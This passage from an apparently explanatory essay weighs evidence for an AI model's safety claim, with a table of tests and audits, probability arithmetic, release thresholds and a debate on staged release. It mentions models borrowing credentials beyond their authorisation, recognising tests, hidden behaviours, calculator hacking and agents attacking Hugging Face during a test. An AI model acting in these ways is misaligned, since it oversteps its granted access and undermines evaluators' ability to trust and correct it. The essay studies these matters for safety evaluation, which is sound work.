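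| 3,000 new tasks, with no unauthorised action noticed | Borrowing credentials when stuck. A model at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would have passed with probability 0.74. | The model recognised 80% of the tasks as tests. Graders noticed 26 of 40 planted actions, so the evaluator assumes they notice half. | Hardly tested |
| Replay of 10,000 tasks from version 7's customers, with one unauthorised action noticed | Failures in ordinary work, including long tasks. A model at the limit would have done this well with probability 0.04. | A model simulated the tool responses, so the real rate may be higher. The graders were the same. | Supported if the real rate is at most 1.5 times the replayed rate |
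| Reruns of version 7's 12 incidents, with and without the failed command | A wrong explanation of those incidents | The reruns can't reveal new faults in version 8. | Survived a likely test of the cause; hardly tested as evidence of the new rate |
| One audit for hidden behaviour, which found nothing | About a third of hidden behaviours like those in AuditBench | Natural faults may be harder or easier to find than planted ones. | Hardly tested |
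| No records of actions in browser sessions | Nothing | The task log doesn't cover them. | Not tested |

Overall, the safety claim is supported if the replays do not understate the real rate by more than a factor of 1.5 and the model takes no more unauthorised actions in browser sessions than the log shows elsewhere.

The evaluator withdraws the verdict if the same graders notice four or more unauthorised actions in the first 10,000 tasks after release. If they notice ten or more, she treats the claim as false.

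The replay's 0.04 comes from the number of incidents she would expect. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 10,000 tasks would include about 10 unauthorised actions, and graders who notice half should flag about 5. They would flag no more than one about 4% of the time. If the real rate is 1.5 times the replayed rate, they should flag only about 3.3, and the chance of flagging no more than one rises to 0.15. A model at the limit would have passed both the written test and the replay with probability 0.74 × 0.15, or about 0.11, which is good enough for the first verdict.

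Much depends on the two assumptions. If the real rate were 5 times the replayed rate, a model at the limit would have passed the replay with probability 0.74. If there were also a 0.1 chance that its failures all happened in browser sessions, the probability of passing everything would be

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 0.59.

The evaluator would then have to describe the claim as hardly tested.

She should also choose the thresholds for reversal before release. The developer forecast that version 8 would take 2.5 unauthorised actions per 10,000 tasks, of which the graders would notice about 1.25. The graders have a 4% chance of noticing four or more if the forecast is right, and a 73% chance if the model is at the limit. Even at the limit, they would notice ten or more only about 3% of the time, so a count that high would be strong evidence that the claim is false.

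### What to do with a weak verdict

The easiest option is to narrow the claim. The developer could exclude browser sessions or claim only a rate below 1 in 100. The claim would then be better supported, but the model would be no safer, so narrowing helps only if customers notice the change and act on it. A customer that mostly uses the browser would need assurance from another source.

Limiting the deployment reduces the harm if the claim is false. Suppose the true rate is 5 in 1,000. A release to a few customers who run 10,000 tasks in total would lead to about 50 unauthorised actions, compared with 5,000 in a million tasks. The developer could also start with customers whose own network records would supply the missing evidence about browser sessions.

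Monitoring can also limit the harm, provided somebody has the authority to act on what it finds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's rule for likely breaches of critical security boundaries. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI disclosed in November that it has also built a system that can stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction. Neither measure helps with actions that the monitoring doesn't detect.

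The developer can also wait. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards with smaller runs and evaluations. It later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its authorised scope. Waiting is most useful when the developer knows what evidence it needs. For version 8, the developer would learn more from a month of collecting network records than from a month of repeating the written test.

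### Whether weak evidence should block a release

Some developers have rules that block a release until they have enough evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its High threshold for dangerous abilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the higher Critical threshold, the company also requires such safeguards during development. This puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, but its own leaders decide what counts as sufficient.

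David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned, argues that the company is too willing to learn from its mistakes after release, an approach he says "guarantees periodic failures" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). He wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's error can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to (People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*).

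Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that nuclear engineers and aviation experts learned many of their lessons from accidents that killed people, which complicates the comparison between AI and those industries. Robinson answers that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown. If he is right, developers can't count on a chance to learn from such an accident.

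The case for staged release is that some evidence appears only after release. A test can't include uses that customers haven't invented yet, and a replay can be badly wrong, as OpenAI's was about calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that no team can draw out a model's full abilities and risks the way the internet will after release. But Mowshowitz concludes that developers should therefore leave a margin when they set their thresholds, which is an argument for more caution before release.

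Staged release also produces little evidence about rare disasters, because the first stage, like a replay, is a small sample and unlikely to include one. If one did occur, the evidence would come too late to prevent it. Staged release is therefore most informative about fairly common failures, and most defensible when those failures are also mild enough to fix.

Blocking the release doesn't remove the risk either, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful model could escape human control before release, so the evidence may be needed before training begins. Extending the rule that far would make it much more burdensome. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage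 of pausing its own training in September as a reason for common standards, so that a cautious developer doesn't fall behind its rivals.

Much of the disagreement is about who bears the damage when a test or an early release goes wrong. Mowshowitz considers some expected damage acceptable if the developer can easily afford to pay for it and does so, but sees unbounded damage as very different. Releasing version 8 to a few customers could meet that condition if those customers have agreed to the risk, keep backups and can revoke the model's access at once. The release would be harder to justify if the model could reach the systems of other companies, which have not agreed to the risk.
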